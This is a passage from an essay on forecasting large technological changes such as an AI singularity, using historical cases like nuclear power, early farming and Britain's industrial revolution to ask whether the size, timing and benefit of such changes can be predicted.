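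A feasible technology can still have little effect, however. One of Muehlhauser's readers gave the example of airships, which people imagined in the seventeenth century and flew in the nineteenth. Writers expected them to capture cities and sink navies. Airships proved feasible but didn't matter very much, because of details such as weak frames and wind resistance. The size of a change depends mostly on its long-run effects on society, which Muehlhauser thinks futurists are bad at predicting. So his judgement supports the claim that very intelligent machines are possible, but not the claim that they will change everything.

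### Networks, reactors and picture telephones

In 1968 J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had both directed the American military's funding of computer research, wrote that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face. They expected online communities to form around shared interests rather than location. They were broadly right about the size of the change but wrong about its date and form. It took about thirty years, and only around half of American adults were online in 2000. They pictured people sitting at consoles attached to large shared computers, but most people ended up buying small computers of their own.

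Later forecasters had far more evidence and still guessed too low. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine, as the science writer Matt Ridley recalls in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at around 72 per cent. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, put the American figure at about 92 per cent and still rising, though they add that Modis never meant his number as strict science. So although it was possible in 1968 to be right about the size of the change while wrong about its date and form, a reader then had no good way of telling that Licklider and Taylor were the people to believe.

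Forecasters correctly predicted the form of nuclear power but overestimated the size of the change it would bring. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the Commission expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had about 100. Engineers built reactors that boiled water and fed the electricity grid, much as planned, and these now supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. The hope of almost free power rested on the fuel, because a little uranium holds a vast amount of energy. But even if the fuel were free, customers would still have to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff, and reactors turned out to be very expensive to build.

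People foresaw the picture telephone more than a century before it became common. In 1878 the cartoonist George du Maurier drew a couple in London talking to their daughter in Ceylon, whom they could see on a screen above the mantelpiece. AT&T, which then ran most of America's telephones, began selling its Picturephone service in Pittsburgh in 1970 for $160 a month. The company knew what the device would do but greatly overestimated how many people would pay for it. Its executives expected a million sets by 1980, but the service never reached 500 subscribers. It was expensive, there was hardly anyone to call, and many people didn't want callers to see them. Video calls became ordinary about four decades later, as a free extra on phones and laptops that people had bought for other reasons.

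We can't tell from three famous cases how often each kind of error occurs, but they show that a forecaster can be right about the size of a change and wrong about its form, or the reverse.

### Amara's law

People who expect a disappointing technology to succeed eventually often cite Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation. Amara held that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but a colleague of Amara's told Ridley that it was probably older and that Amara considered it more an observation than a law. Licklider had already printed a similar maxim in 1965, that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten. Three years later, he predicted better conversation by computer in "a few years".

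Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), an economics column, offers an explanation for each half of the law. In the short run, engineers overlook the ordinary obstacles between a good product and its users. The MP3 format shrank music files in the 1990s and the music-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them, but there were no licences or ways to pay. In the long run, people overcome the obstacles and then build on each other's solutions. Two decades after Napster, streaming had changed how people produce, discover and pay for music, and no one had designed that outcome. The column also describes a company that sold dentists software for spotting cavities in X-rays. The dentists liked the coloured overlay most, because they could show it to patients reluctant to have a filling.

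This account is plausible, but its examples are technologies that succeeded. Nobody seems to have run a fair test of Amara's law, which would start with a list of new technologies made before anyone knew which would succeed, collect forecasts of their effects five and twenty-five years ahead, and compare the forecasts with what happened.

The closest research is on the "hype cycle", a curve that the consultancy Gartner uses to show expectations of a technology soaring, collapsing and recovering. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) found that Gartner's own data did not match the curve well. *Worth Reading* (2020) briefly summarises the investor Michael Mullany's review of twenty years of Gartner's charts, which found that many technologies died out and that nobody noticed some of the major ones even as they were becoming mainstream. The Economist extended Mullany's work in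 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that about six in ten of the technologies that slump do not recover.

These studies can't refute Amara, because they measure excitement and he was talking about effects. But they do count against treating a slump as a promising sign, because failure follows a slump more often than recovery does.

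Other research bears on one half of the law at a time. Psychologists have found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a tendency called the planning fallacy. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) reports on studies of hundreds of business students, in which groups were even more over-optimistic than individuals. The same bias may affect the heads of AI companies, who are forecasting when their own teams will finish.

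On the second half, *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) extends past trends in the cost of many technologies and compares the results with what happened. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to eleven years ahead. At longer horizons, progress was, if anything, slightly slower than the trend implied. These forecasts came from a formula, and people may well be more pessimistic. But the result gives no sign that technology itself tends to speed up after people stop paying attention. If Amara was right about the long run, the reason is probably what people do with a technology once they have it.

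Amara also never defined the long run, so a defender of his law can always say that it has yet to arrive. That defense is available even for nuclear power, where the expectations of 1954 would still be too high more than seventy years later. Ridley suggests that expectations are about right fifteen years ahead, but that is his own guess.

### Why "something big" is the safer bet

A better argument for separating size from date and form uses only simple probability. A broad claim is always at least as likely as any narrower claim that it includes. The table shows the chances an imaginary forecaster gives to a change as large as industrialisation, sorted by when it comes and what causes it first. All the numbers are invented.

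| First cause | 2030s | 2040s | 2050–2100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 8% | 7% | 5% | 20% |
| Biology, such as ending ageing | 1% | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| Something nobody has thought of | 1% | 2% | 7% | 10% |
| Any cause | 10% | 12% | 18% | 40% |

This forecaster puts the chance of a huge change this century at 40 per cent, but she gives only 8 per cent to the scenario she thinks most likely, in which AI causes it in the 2030s. She should expect a detailed account of that scenario to be wrong, but she still has good reason to take the prospect of a huge change seriously.

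In verses from 1791 that Ridley quotes, the physician and poet Erasmus Darwin imagined that steam would soon pull barges, drive cars and carry "flying-chariots" through the air. Steam did move boats and trains some decades later, but practical aeroplanes needed the petrol engine. Darwin was still right that engines would carry people by land, water and air.

Vinge used the same reasoning in 1983. As Fisher and Severini point out, he was more certain that the singularity would come than he was of the process behind it, which he said could not yet be predicted and was "not important". He could reasonably be more certain of the event than of any one process, but not more certain than he was that at least one of the possible processes would produce it. The processes were therefore important, and by 1993 he had listed four of them.

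Kurzweil argues that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve, but that by then a newer technology has started a steeper curve and takes over. Computing has followed this pattern, moving from mechanical relays to valves, transistors and chips. Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, replies that the whole series may be one large S-curve and that we may be halfway up it. At that point, the two possibilities would look much the same. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take, but the timing matters a great deal to anyone planning their life.

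The table's third row is its weakest. The forecaster can give reasons for her AI figures and defend them against an expert, but her 10 per cent for something nobody has thought of is little more than a feeling. Adding rows like this one is an easy way to make a broad forecast look strong.

### Nielsen's three steps

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divided Vinge's prediction into three events, each of which can happen only if the one before it does:

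- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within a hundred years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people.
- C: this transforms the world so much that it becomes unrecognisable.

The probability of the singularity is then

*p*(C) = *p*(C|B) × *p*(B|A) × *p*(A)

where *p*(B|A) means the probability of B if A has happened. Nielsen did not claim to know any of these numbers. He asked what range a reasonable person could defend for each.

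| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| *p*(A), human-level computers | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| *p*(B\|A), rapid self-improvement | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| *p*(C\|B), an unrecognisable world | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| *p*(C), the singularity | 0.2% to 73% | 1% to 51% |

He defends the ranges by arguing that a very high or very low probability would require knowledge nobody has. Someone who gave human-level AI a 1 per cent chance, for example, would need a deep understanding of how human thought works and why computers can't match it.

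Only the last step concerns the size of the change. The first step already specifies a form, computers, and a loose date. Nielsen argues for his limits on the first two steps, but for the third he says only that he would choose a tighter range. Yet the slow hospitals, the drug trials and the licensing laws matter at this third step. An AI could improve itself a thousandfold and still leave the world recognisable for a long time, if most of what people want depends on something other than intelligence.

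If everyone agreed that human-level AI had arrived, *p*(A) would be 1, and Nielsen's moderate range for the probability of a singularity would run from 6 to 64 per cent. The question that gets most of the attention would be settled, but disagreement about the other two would still leave a tenfold range.

The lower limits also depend on how many steps there are. If someone divided the same story into six steps and allowed a minimum of 0.1 for each, the lowest reasonable probability would fall from one in 500 to one in a million. A sceptic could therefore use more steps to avoid the result Nielsen finds striking, that even a committed sceptic ends up with a chance worth taking seriously. His chain of steps also starts with computers, so it leaves out every other route to a transformed world.

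### When date and form matter after all

Sometimes a forecast of a change's size depends entirely on one mechanism. Von Foerster's prediction of an infinite population followed from a loop in which more people led to faster growth. Once parents began choosing smaller families, there was no other reason to expect an infinite population.

The forecaster in the invented table is in a better position. If she became certain that AI could never cause a huge change, she would still have 20 points on other causes and 60 on no such change, so her estimate would fall from 40 per cent to 25. A colleague might report the same 40 per cent but put 36 points on AI and 4 on other causes. If he ruled out AI, his estimate would fall to about 6 per cent.

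Most people who predict a singularity resemble the colleague. Vinge's four routes all lead to greater-than-human intelligence, and he expected this intelligence to cause the changes that followed. If much greater intelligence gave much less power over the world than he assumed, none of the four routes would produce the changes he predicted.

A forecaster who is predicting speed also can't separate the size of a change from its date. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year becomes about 19 times larger in a century. To do the same in a decade, it would have to grow by 34 per cent a year. If someone predicted that growth within a decade and it took a century, they would be right about the size but wrong about the speed, which is what made the prediction remarkable. Clark defines the singularity as a drastic speeding up of science, and Hassabis expects his new industrial revolution to take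 a decade. Because both are predicting speed, they could be vague about when the change starts but not about how long it takes.

A missed date is evidence against a forecast of a change's size, even when the forecast is logically independent of the date. Suppose you think a great change has a 60 per cent chance of coming within thirty years, spread evenly at 2 per cent a year, and a 40 per cent chance of never coming. If twenty years pass without the change, that eliminates 40 of the 60 percentage points. The last ten years still have 20 points and "never" has 40, so the chance that the change will come is now 20 out of 60, or 33 per cent. The table compares this with a forecaster who spreads the same 60 per cent over a hundred years.

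| Years without the change | Spread over 30 years | Spread over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 50% | 57% |
| 20 | 33% | 55% |
| 30 | 0% | 51% |

The forecaster with the wide range has little reason to lower his estimate as the years pass, because he never claimed to know much about the date. The one with the narrow range can't still put the chance of the change at 60 per cent after thirty years, unless she has learned something new in the meantime. For example, Good's date for an ultraintelligent machine passed in 2000, which should have made his supporters less confident, but AI's progress since then is a good reason to have become more confident again.

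### Can anyone predict future knowledge?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought forecasts of this kind were hopeless in principle. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, which no rational method can predict. Anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover in 2060 would already have discovered it.

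Popper's argument works very well against forecasts of form, because anyone who could describe a cheap fusion reactor in enough detail would have designed one. It works less well against forecasts of size, because we can often tell that people will solve a problem before we know how they will do it. In the 1970s engineers could reasonably expect chips to go on getting cheaper for decades, though nobody yet knew most of the methods. *How predictable is technological progress?* supports this for costs in general. Its formula uses no information about future inventions, yet it predicted fairly well how large the errors in its own forecasts would be.

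Popper did not object to conditional predictions, which state what will happen if certain conditions hold. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, Masrani uses Popper to argue against people who plan for the very distant future. He notes their reply that astronomers and climate scientists routinely make long-run predictions, so the question is which kinds are possible. Nielsen's third step is a conditional prediction, since it is about what would happen if machines had already become far more intelligent than people.

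But in that case the machines' discoveries would transform the world, and by Popper's argument nobody can know in advance what those discoveries would be. We might have good grounds to expect the machines to discover a great deal but almost none for describing the result, so a detailed picture of life after the singularity deserves much less trust than the claim that life would be very different.

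### "It will happen eventually"

When a predicted date passes and nothing has happened, forecasters often say they were right in substance and merely early. Tetlock heard this so often from the political experts he studied that he named it the off-on-timing defence. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) lists it among the classic excuses of forecasters in trouble, along with the claim that the event nearly happened. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book on expert judgement adds bad luck as another excuse.

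Experts use these excuses selectively. In *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, Tetlock (1998) found that they readily believed history had almost gone differently when this excused a failed forecast, but were much less willing to believe it when it suggested that a successful forecast had almost failed. The experts who most wanted simple, definite answers were especially keen to believe they had almost been right. Tetlock also recognised that people could judge such reasoning very differently, since some forecasts do fail through bad luck.

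Some forecasts really are early. The excuse is legitimate if the forecaster's original reason for expecting a large change still holds. He should be able to name what delayed the change, and the obstacle should be temporary, as old factory buildings were for electric motors. His confidence should have fallen by roughly the amounts in the last table. He should also commit to a new date, unlike Kurzweil, who kept moving his date for rapidly lengthening lives.

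AT&T could claim to have been early with the idea of video calls, because prices later fell and there were more people to call. It couldn't say the same about the size of its business, since people wanted video calls mainly once they cost nothing extra. Strauss couldn't claim to have been early at all, because cheap fuel was never going to make electricity too cheap to meter.

A predicted date can even prove roughly right when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams, writing in 1909, expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Several technology executives announced the singularity in 2026. If they are right, Adams missed by only a year, but he was lucky, because he had extrapolated from the world's coal output, which he believed was doubling every ten years. At that rate it would have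 risen several thousandfold by now, but it has risen about tenfold.

### Testing a forecast of size

Four questions help to show whether a forecast of size can stand without its date and form.

1. If you delete every word about speed, is there still a prediction? "AI will do most jobs" survives, while "AI will speed up science drastically" does not.
2. If you cross out the named technology, how much of the probability is left?
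3. If you move the date by thirty years, does the reason for expecting the change still hold?
4. What could happen in the next ten years that would make the forecaster less confident?

One forecast that does well on all four is that the world economy will keep growing at about 3 per cent a year, and so be several times larger by 2100. It doesn't depend on any single invention, and slower growth would delay the result without removing the reason to expect it. A decade of stagnation would be clear evidence against it. But few people would call a continuation of current growth a singularity.

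The prediction that machines will do every job, and thereby transform society, does less well. It would still hold if the machines arrived later, since they would matter about as much in 2090 as in 2035, or if they used a different kind of AI, since it doesn't depend on how they work. But it would fail without AI, and it assumes that people would let the machines do the jobs. So the size of this change can be predicted without its date or the details of its form, but not without the general mechanism. The last question is hardest to answer for Altman's gentle singularity, because he expects every new wonder to feel routine.

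### Acting without a date

A forecast of size with no date can still guide decisions about precautions that cost little each year and would be useful whenever the change came. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a precaution costs £1 million a year and would save £200 million if the change arrived. It is worth buying if the chance of the change is at least 0.5 per cent a year. The forecaster who spread 60 per cent over a hundred years puts the chance at 0.6 per cent a year, so he should pay. So should the other forecaster, who now puts it at about 3.3 per cent a year after twenty years without the change. If the precaution cost £5 million a year, the chance would have to be at least 2.5 per cent, and only she should pay. The two would then have to settle their disagreement about dates before they could agree on a policy.

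It also helps to choose policies that don't depend on the form the change takes. A city council in 1895 that expected some kind of motor vehicle to remake its streets could sensibly have kept land free for wider roads, but it would have been foolish to install charging points for electric cabs in every square. Governments can deal with an unknown date by writing laws that take effect when something measurable happens, such as an AI passing a particular test, rather than in a particular year. They need to agree beforehand on what to measure and have someone outside the AI companies measure it.

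Other decisions can't be made this way. A student choosing between a two-year course and ten years of medical training needs some idea of when machines might do a doctor's work. A bank lending for a power station that will take thirty years to pay for itself also needs some idea of when major changes might come. A woman of 55 who hears that AI will one day make everyone rich still doesn't know whether she can stop paying into her pension.

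## Did earlier transformations improve the lives of those who went through them?

A transformation can benefit people in the long run and still make life worse for those who live through it. The only past changes close in size to the one people expect from a singularity were farming, which began in the Middle East about 12,000 years ago, and industrialisation, which began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. Both eventually allowed the world to support many more people, and industrialisation made most of them much richer. It is less clear that either helped the first few generations.

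Two cases can't prove much. If changes of this size harmed the first generations only half the time, there would still be a one in four chance of finding harm in both. The evidence on farming is a little better, because people in several parts of the world took it up independently and researchers can compare them. Industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and every later country could copy Britain's machines and learn from its mistakes.

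### The bones of early farmers

Early farmers left no written records, so researchers judge their health mainly from skeletons. Children who are often hungry or ill tend to become shorter adults. Hunger and illness can also leave small holes in the skull and bands of thin enamel on the teeth.

In the 1980s researchers found that people in many places became shorter when they took up farming, and that their bones showed more signs of disease. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, a review article, reports that most later studies agree, although a few found no loss of height or even a small gain. Farmers ate a narrower range of foods than hunters did and could starve if a crop failed. They also lived in settled villages, which exposed them to more infections.

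But height depends on genes as well as health. If short farmers moved into a region and replaced tall hunters, the skeletons would get shorter even if both groups were equally healthy. This seems to have happened to some extent in Europe. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia*, a study of ancient DNA, found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall and that genetic height fell sharply when farming arrived.

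Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two causes. They studied 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago and whose remains included usable DNA and intact long bones. They estimated each person's height from the bones and compared it with the height predicted from their DNA. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. People then grew taller in each later period, regaining 3.3 cm by the Iron Age.

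The result is suggestive but not very secure. If farming had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in 25. The sample included only 23 hunter-gatherers, and the DNA predictions explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in height, so some genetic differences were probably left uncorrected. When the researchers added a broader measure of ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, which could easily be chance. They think this correction goes too far, because it partly counts the same genes twice, but they advise caution. They also cite an earlier study of 1,159 skeletons, in which Cox and colleagues found that the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers were about equally tall.

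Where height did fall, it recovered slowly. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, examined 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and described a gradual recovery over 6,000 years, or about 240 generations.

### Were early farmers worse off?

Early farmers' short stature doesn't necessarily mean they had worse lives. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, a study of the central Mediterranean, suggests that they may have been small partly because they had more children, closer together, which left less energy for growth. Disease could also explain their size, and both explanations could be true.

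Marks of illness on bones are ambiguous too. Among skeletons complete enough to check, Marciniak and colleagues found at least one such mark on 14 of 18 early farmers, but also on 12 of 13 people from the Bronze Age, when height had largely recovered. An infection that kills a child quickly leaves no mark on the bones, so more marks can mean that more sick children survived.

Population growth is the best argument that farming succeeded. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* explains that settled life shortens the gap between births, which lets a population grow. But the growth was extremely slow. By Yakovenko's figures, the world's population took nearly three thousand years to triple. At that rate, a village of 100 people would gain one person every 26 years. Farming regions must have grown faster than the world as a whole, but even at ten times that rate, the village would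 gain only one person every two or three years.

Slow population growth with more births implies that many children died. Suppose, for illustration, that hunter-gatherer women had four children, of whom two lived to become parents, and that farming women had six. Even if the farming population grew at ten times the world rate, only about 2.2 of the six would become parents. The number who died young or never had children would rise from 2 to 3.8 for each mother. These early deaths could have been the greatest harm farming did, but adult height doesn't reflect them because these children never became adults.

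Returning to hunting would also have been hard. Once a valley held several times as many people as hunting could feed, most of them would have starved without crops. Farming may therefore have spread because farmers outnumbered everyone else, whether or not it made them happier. Someone who thinks it good that more people get to live may still count the change as a gain, but we can't test that view by studying skeletons.

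### Engels' pause

Britain's industrial revolution left much better records, though historians still disagree about how to interpret them. In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. In *Engels’ pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) named the period after him and compared output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

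Allen uses a single mechanism to explain why wages stalled and why they recovered. The new technology made workers more productive, but only with enough capital, including machines, buildings and housing in the growing towns. Capital was scarce, so the annual return to its owners rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for new investment had to come from profits and rents. As profits rose, capitalists invested more, until there was enough capital for wages to keep up with output. In Allen's simulations, the stall in wages almost disappears if the population doesn't grow, because the country no longer has to house and equip so many new workers.

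The 12 per cent figure comes from the economic historian Charles Feinstein, and others have produced much higher ones. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) lists the main alternatives, including those of Gregory Clark and of Humphries and Weisdorf. The last column of the table shows how much a worker would gain over a forty-year career at each rate.

| Estimate | Rise from 1780 to 1840 | Gain over forty years |
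|---|---|---|
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% | 8% |
| Real wages, Allen | 18% | 12% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 22% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% | 29% |
| Output per worker, Crafts | 38.4% | 24% |

The gain over a working life would be 71 per cent at the rate Allen gives for 1840 to 1900. So even on the most optimistic estimate, the first generations gained much less than their grandchildren.

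The estimates differ mainly because historians disagree about prices. *Pessimism preserved*, an earlier paper by Allen, combined the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's price data and got a result close to Feinstein's. Allen was hardly neutral, but Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the higher estimates. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein (1998) considered unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns as well as wages, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

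Crafts accepts that wages grew slowly but disputes that employers took the workers' share. Factory goods such as cotton cloth became cheap, but workers spent much of their money on other things. Wages could therefore rise relative to the price of cloth while buying little more bread. Measured against the price of everything Britain produced, wages roughly kept up with output. On this basis, workers' share of national income rose from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44 per cent. Profits still rose sharply, but at the expense of landowners.

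Crafts also asks what would have happened without industry. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew more than twice as fast as the old economy could have sustained without wages falling. He estimates that in earlier centuries such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead they rose by almost 12 per cent. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of industry if economic growth was itself one reason the population rose so fast.

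### Long hours and deadly towns

Workers' gains were small, and Vickers and Ziebarth (2019) point out in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* that people also worked longer hours, often in appalling conditions. If the working year grew 12 per cent longer, a 12 per cent rise in annual pay would leave hourly pay unchanged.

Many people also had to move to towns, where they were more likely to die young. Around 1840, life expectancy at birth was about 40 in England as a whole but only in the mid-twenties in Manchester, mainly because so many small children died. Coal accounted for about a third of the extra deaths in towns. Vickers and Ziebarth cite research by Beach and Hanlon, who found that infant mortality was about 7 per cent higher where coal use was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between places.

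Some of these evils existed before industry. Large cities had been unhealthy since Roman times, and poor families had always put their children to work. But industry drew far more people into such cities, and Allen notes that Britain built its new towns as cheaply as it could. The return on capital was so high partly because capital was scarce, and good housing and sewers were part of what was missing.

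### The gains that came later

Life has improved enormously since then. World life expectancy was about 30 in 1800 and is now about 73. Nearly all of that gain came after 1900, more than a century after Watt's steam engine.

The share of people in extreme poverty, now defined as living on less than about three dollars a day, has fallen from perhaps three-quarters in 1820 to about a tenth. The 1820 figure is a rough reconstruction. Because the population has grown so much, the number of extremely poor people is about the same as it was then, around 800 million, but the number who are not extremely poor has risen from under 300 million to more than 7 billion.

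### Who is missing from the averages

British wage figures leave out many of the people who made British industry possible. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860, and by then they were growing most of the cotton that British mills spun. The new machines made cotton more valuable, which made it more profitable to own people who could pick it, so the early industrial revolution expanded slavery. An average that included enslaved people's lack of freedom as well as British pay would look much worse.

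In India, cheap cloth from British factories ruined many hand spinners and weavers. Indian life expectancy was only a little over 30 when British rule ended in 1947, and it is now about 72. Historians disagree about how much British rule was to blame, but the gains clearly reached most Indians several generations after they reached most Britons.

Studies of early farmers have a similar gap. Farmers who moved into Europe took over land where hunter-gatherers had lived. Researchers can learn something about the farmers' health from their skeletons, but very little about what happened to the people the farmers displaced.

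Farmed animals are missing from nearly all such comparisons. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about ten per person. Most are chickens, and most of those spend their short lives in crowded sheds. Farming brought these animals under human control, and industrial methods made it possible to keep so many. Anyone who thinks their suffering matters, even if much less than a person's, can't judge the two transformations by human welfare alone.

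### Two claims about different periods

The online essay *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that large technological changes often do harm for generations before they do good. Ord starts from the claim that long-term progress has tended to make people's lives "longer, freer, and more prosperous". The essay accepts the long-run benefits but criticises him for passing over the earlier harm. It holds that farming and industry both harmed the vast majority of those immediately affected.

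These claims are compatible because Ord's is about the whole sequence of generations, while the essay's is about workers who lived through the early decades. On Allen's figures, British real wages rose by 12 per cent between 1780 and 1840 but by about 150 per cent between 1780 and 1900. A weaver born in 1780 would have been 60 when the pause ended in 1840, and she probably died long before the largest gains, most of which went to her great-grandchildren.

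The essay overstates its case in places. It describes about ten thousand years of much worse health after farming began, but in the European studies people had regained most of the lost height within roughly 4,500 to 6,000 years. "Vast majority" is also too strong for Britain, where even the pessimists find a small rise in average wages. The harm there fell mainly on particular groups, such as displaced craftsmen and small children in industrial towns.

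The essay adds writing, iron and the combination of electricity and computing to its list of harmful changes, but its evidence for these cases is answers from ChatGPT. As the essay acknowledges, ChatGPT listed only benefits when first asked about their early effects, and gave the harms after a second, leading question. This is weak evidence, so the argument still depends mostly on farming and industry.

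The essay's exceptions are vaccines, sanitation and refrigeration, which helped people almost immediately. Its explanation is that these technologies meet a need directly, whereas new ways of producing and organising tend to give more power to people who already have it. Medical discoveries by AI might therefore help patients quickly even while the same AI made it harder for them to earn a living.

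### What decided who gained

In Britain, the early gains went mostly to people who owned what the new technology required. Workers gained later because new looms were useless without people to run them. As capitalists built more looms, they had to compete for labour. This might not happen with machines that can do every job. More capital would then mean more machine workers, and employers would not need to raise human wages. People would have to benefit in some other way, such as owning shares in the machines or receiving payments from the government.

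Governments also affected who gained, sometimes by accident. Vickers and Ziebarth note that England's old Poor Law, which dated from about 1600 and was meant for years of bad harvests, ended up supporting people who had lost their work to machines. Towns became healthier when public authorities paid for clean water and sewers. Enslaved people's prospects depended almost entirely on the law, and no rise in productivity could have freed them without a legal change.

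### Would a faster change be kinder?

The essay suggests that the bad period may get shorter with each transformation. If it lasted 10,000 years for farming and 100 for industry, the next might last about one year. Like Hanson's series of economic jumps, this pattern is drawn from two cases, and the 10,000-year figure is probably too high.

One clear advantage of a shorter transition is that the people who suffered from it could live to enjoy the results. A woman who is 30 when her wages stop rising will be 90 at the end of a sixty-year pause but 35 at the end of a five-year one.

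But a faster change could also do more damage while it lasts. In Allen's model, technology raised workers' effectiveness by 0.4 per cent a year before 1800 and 1.3 per cent a year afterwards, and that acceleration was enough to hold wages back for decades. A singularity would involve a far larger one. AI might shorten the delay by helping people to build factories and houses faster, but it would do less to speed up the other adjustments. Many older workers can stay in a trade that declines over forty years while their children learn something else, but if it disappears in three, nearly everyone in it has to find new work at once.

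Some harms also outlast the transition. The essay warns that even a brief transition could include a nuclear war or a biological attack, and later prosperity wouldn't help the people killed.

The precedents therefore give some reason to hope that the transition will be shorter, but no reason to expect it to be gentler. Much depends on whether institutions can adapt quickly enough. In 1854 the doctor John Snow traced an outbreak of cholera in London to a water pump, and Parliament passed a major Public Health Act 21 years later, in 1875. If Hassabis is right that the next industrial revolution will take a decade, a law that took 21 years would pass only after the revolution had ended.

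## Does the size of a change tell us whether it will be good?

Hope or fear about AI needs a reason to think the change will go well or badly, and it isn't obvious that the size of the change provides one. Farming and industry both harmed many people on the way to helping many more. Yet people often conclude that we should be hopeful, or that we should be afraid, just from the claim that AI will transform everything.

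Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, once attracted similar predictions. Daniel Sarewitz and Edward Woodhouse wrote that society might be barely recognisable in a century, with possibilities ranging "from wonderful to dire". They predicted a large change without predicting whether it would be good. Many enthusiasts were less careful. In *Talkin' 'Bout a (Nanotechnological) Revolution*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined a political revolutionary making the enthusiasts' claims. Sparrow thought most people would be outraged to learn that an unelected group was planning to reshape society so radically. The promised change is equally large in both cases, so the hope or outrage must come from something else, such as what people assume about engineers and revolutionaries.

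### Why size cannot change the sign

Let *M* be the size of a change. Suppose that, for each unit of size, the change brings a gain *g* with probability *p* and otherwise a loss *l*. Its expected value, the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

expected value = *M*(*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*)

*M* multiplies everything in the bracket, so a larger *M* makes a good bet better and a bad bet worse, but it can't turn one into the other.

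Suppose a new machine has a 60 per cent chance of making a town £3 million a year richer and a 40 per cent chance of making it £5 million a year poorer. The expected value is 0.6 × £3 million − 0.4 × £5 million, a loss of £200,000 a year. If 100 towns get the machine and it turns out the same way in all of them, the expected loss is £20 million a year.

The bet breaks even when *pg* = (1 − *p*)*l*, which means that

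*p* = *l* / (*g* + *l*)

In this example, the break-even probability is 62.5 per cent. The table gives the expected value in millions of pounds a year for different sizes and probabilities.

| Number of towns | 60% chance of a gain | 62.5% chance | 65% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 10 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| 100 | −20 | 0 | +20 |

Making the change a hundred times larger never alters the sign, but raising the probability by five points does.

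The larger the change, the more it is worth to improve the odds. Each percentage point added to *p* is worth *M*(*g* + *l*)/100, which is £80,000 a year for one town and £8 million for a hundred. Someone who expects an immense change therefore has a strong reason to try to make it go well, even if they don't know whether to be hopeful.

The formula uses the same *p*, *g* and *l* for changes of every size. The serious arguments for hope and fear are arguments that at least one of these varies with size.

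### Reasons to fear a large change

Suppose a house is at 18°C and its owner would be most comfortable at 20°C. If somebody raises or lowers the temperature by one degree at random, the owner has an even chance of being more comfortable. If they change it by ten degrees, the house ends up at 8°C or 28°C, and both are worse. The chance of an improvement falls as the change gets larger. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher used similar reasoning to argue that large mutations are very unlikely to benefit an organism.

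A pessimist can say the same about society. People evolved to suit some of the conditions they live in and built others to suit themselves, so a large change that nobody directs will probably make things worse.

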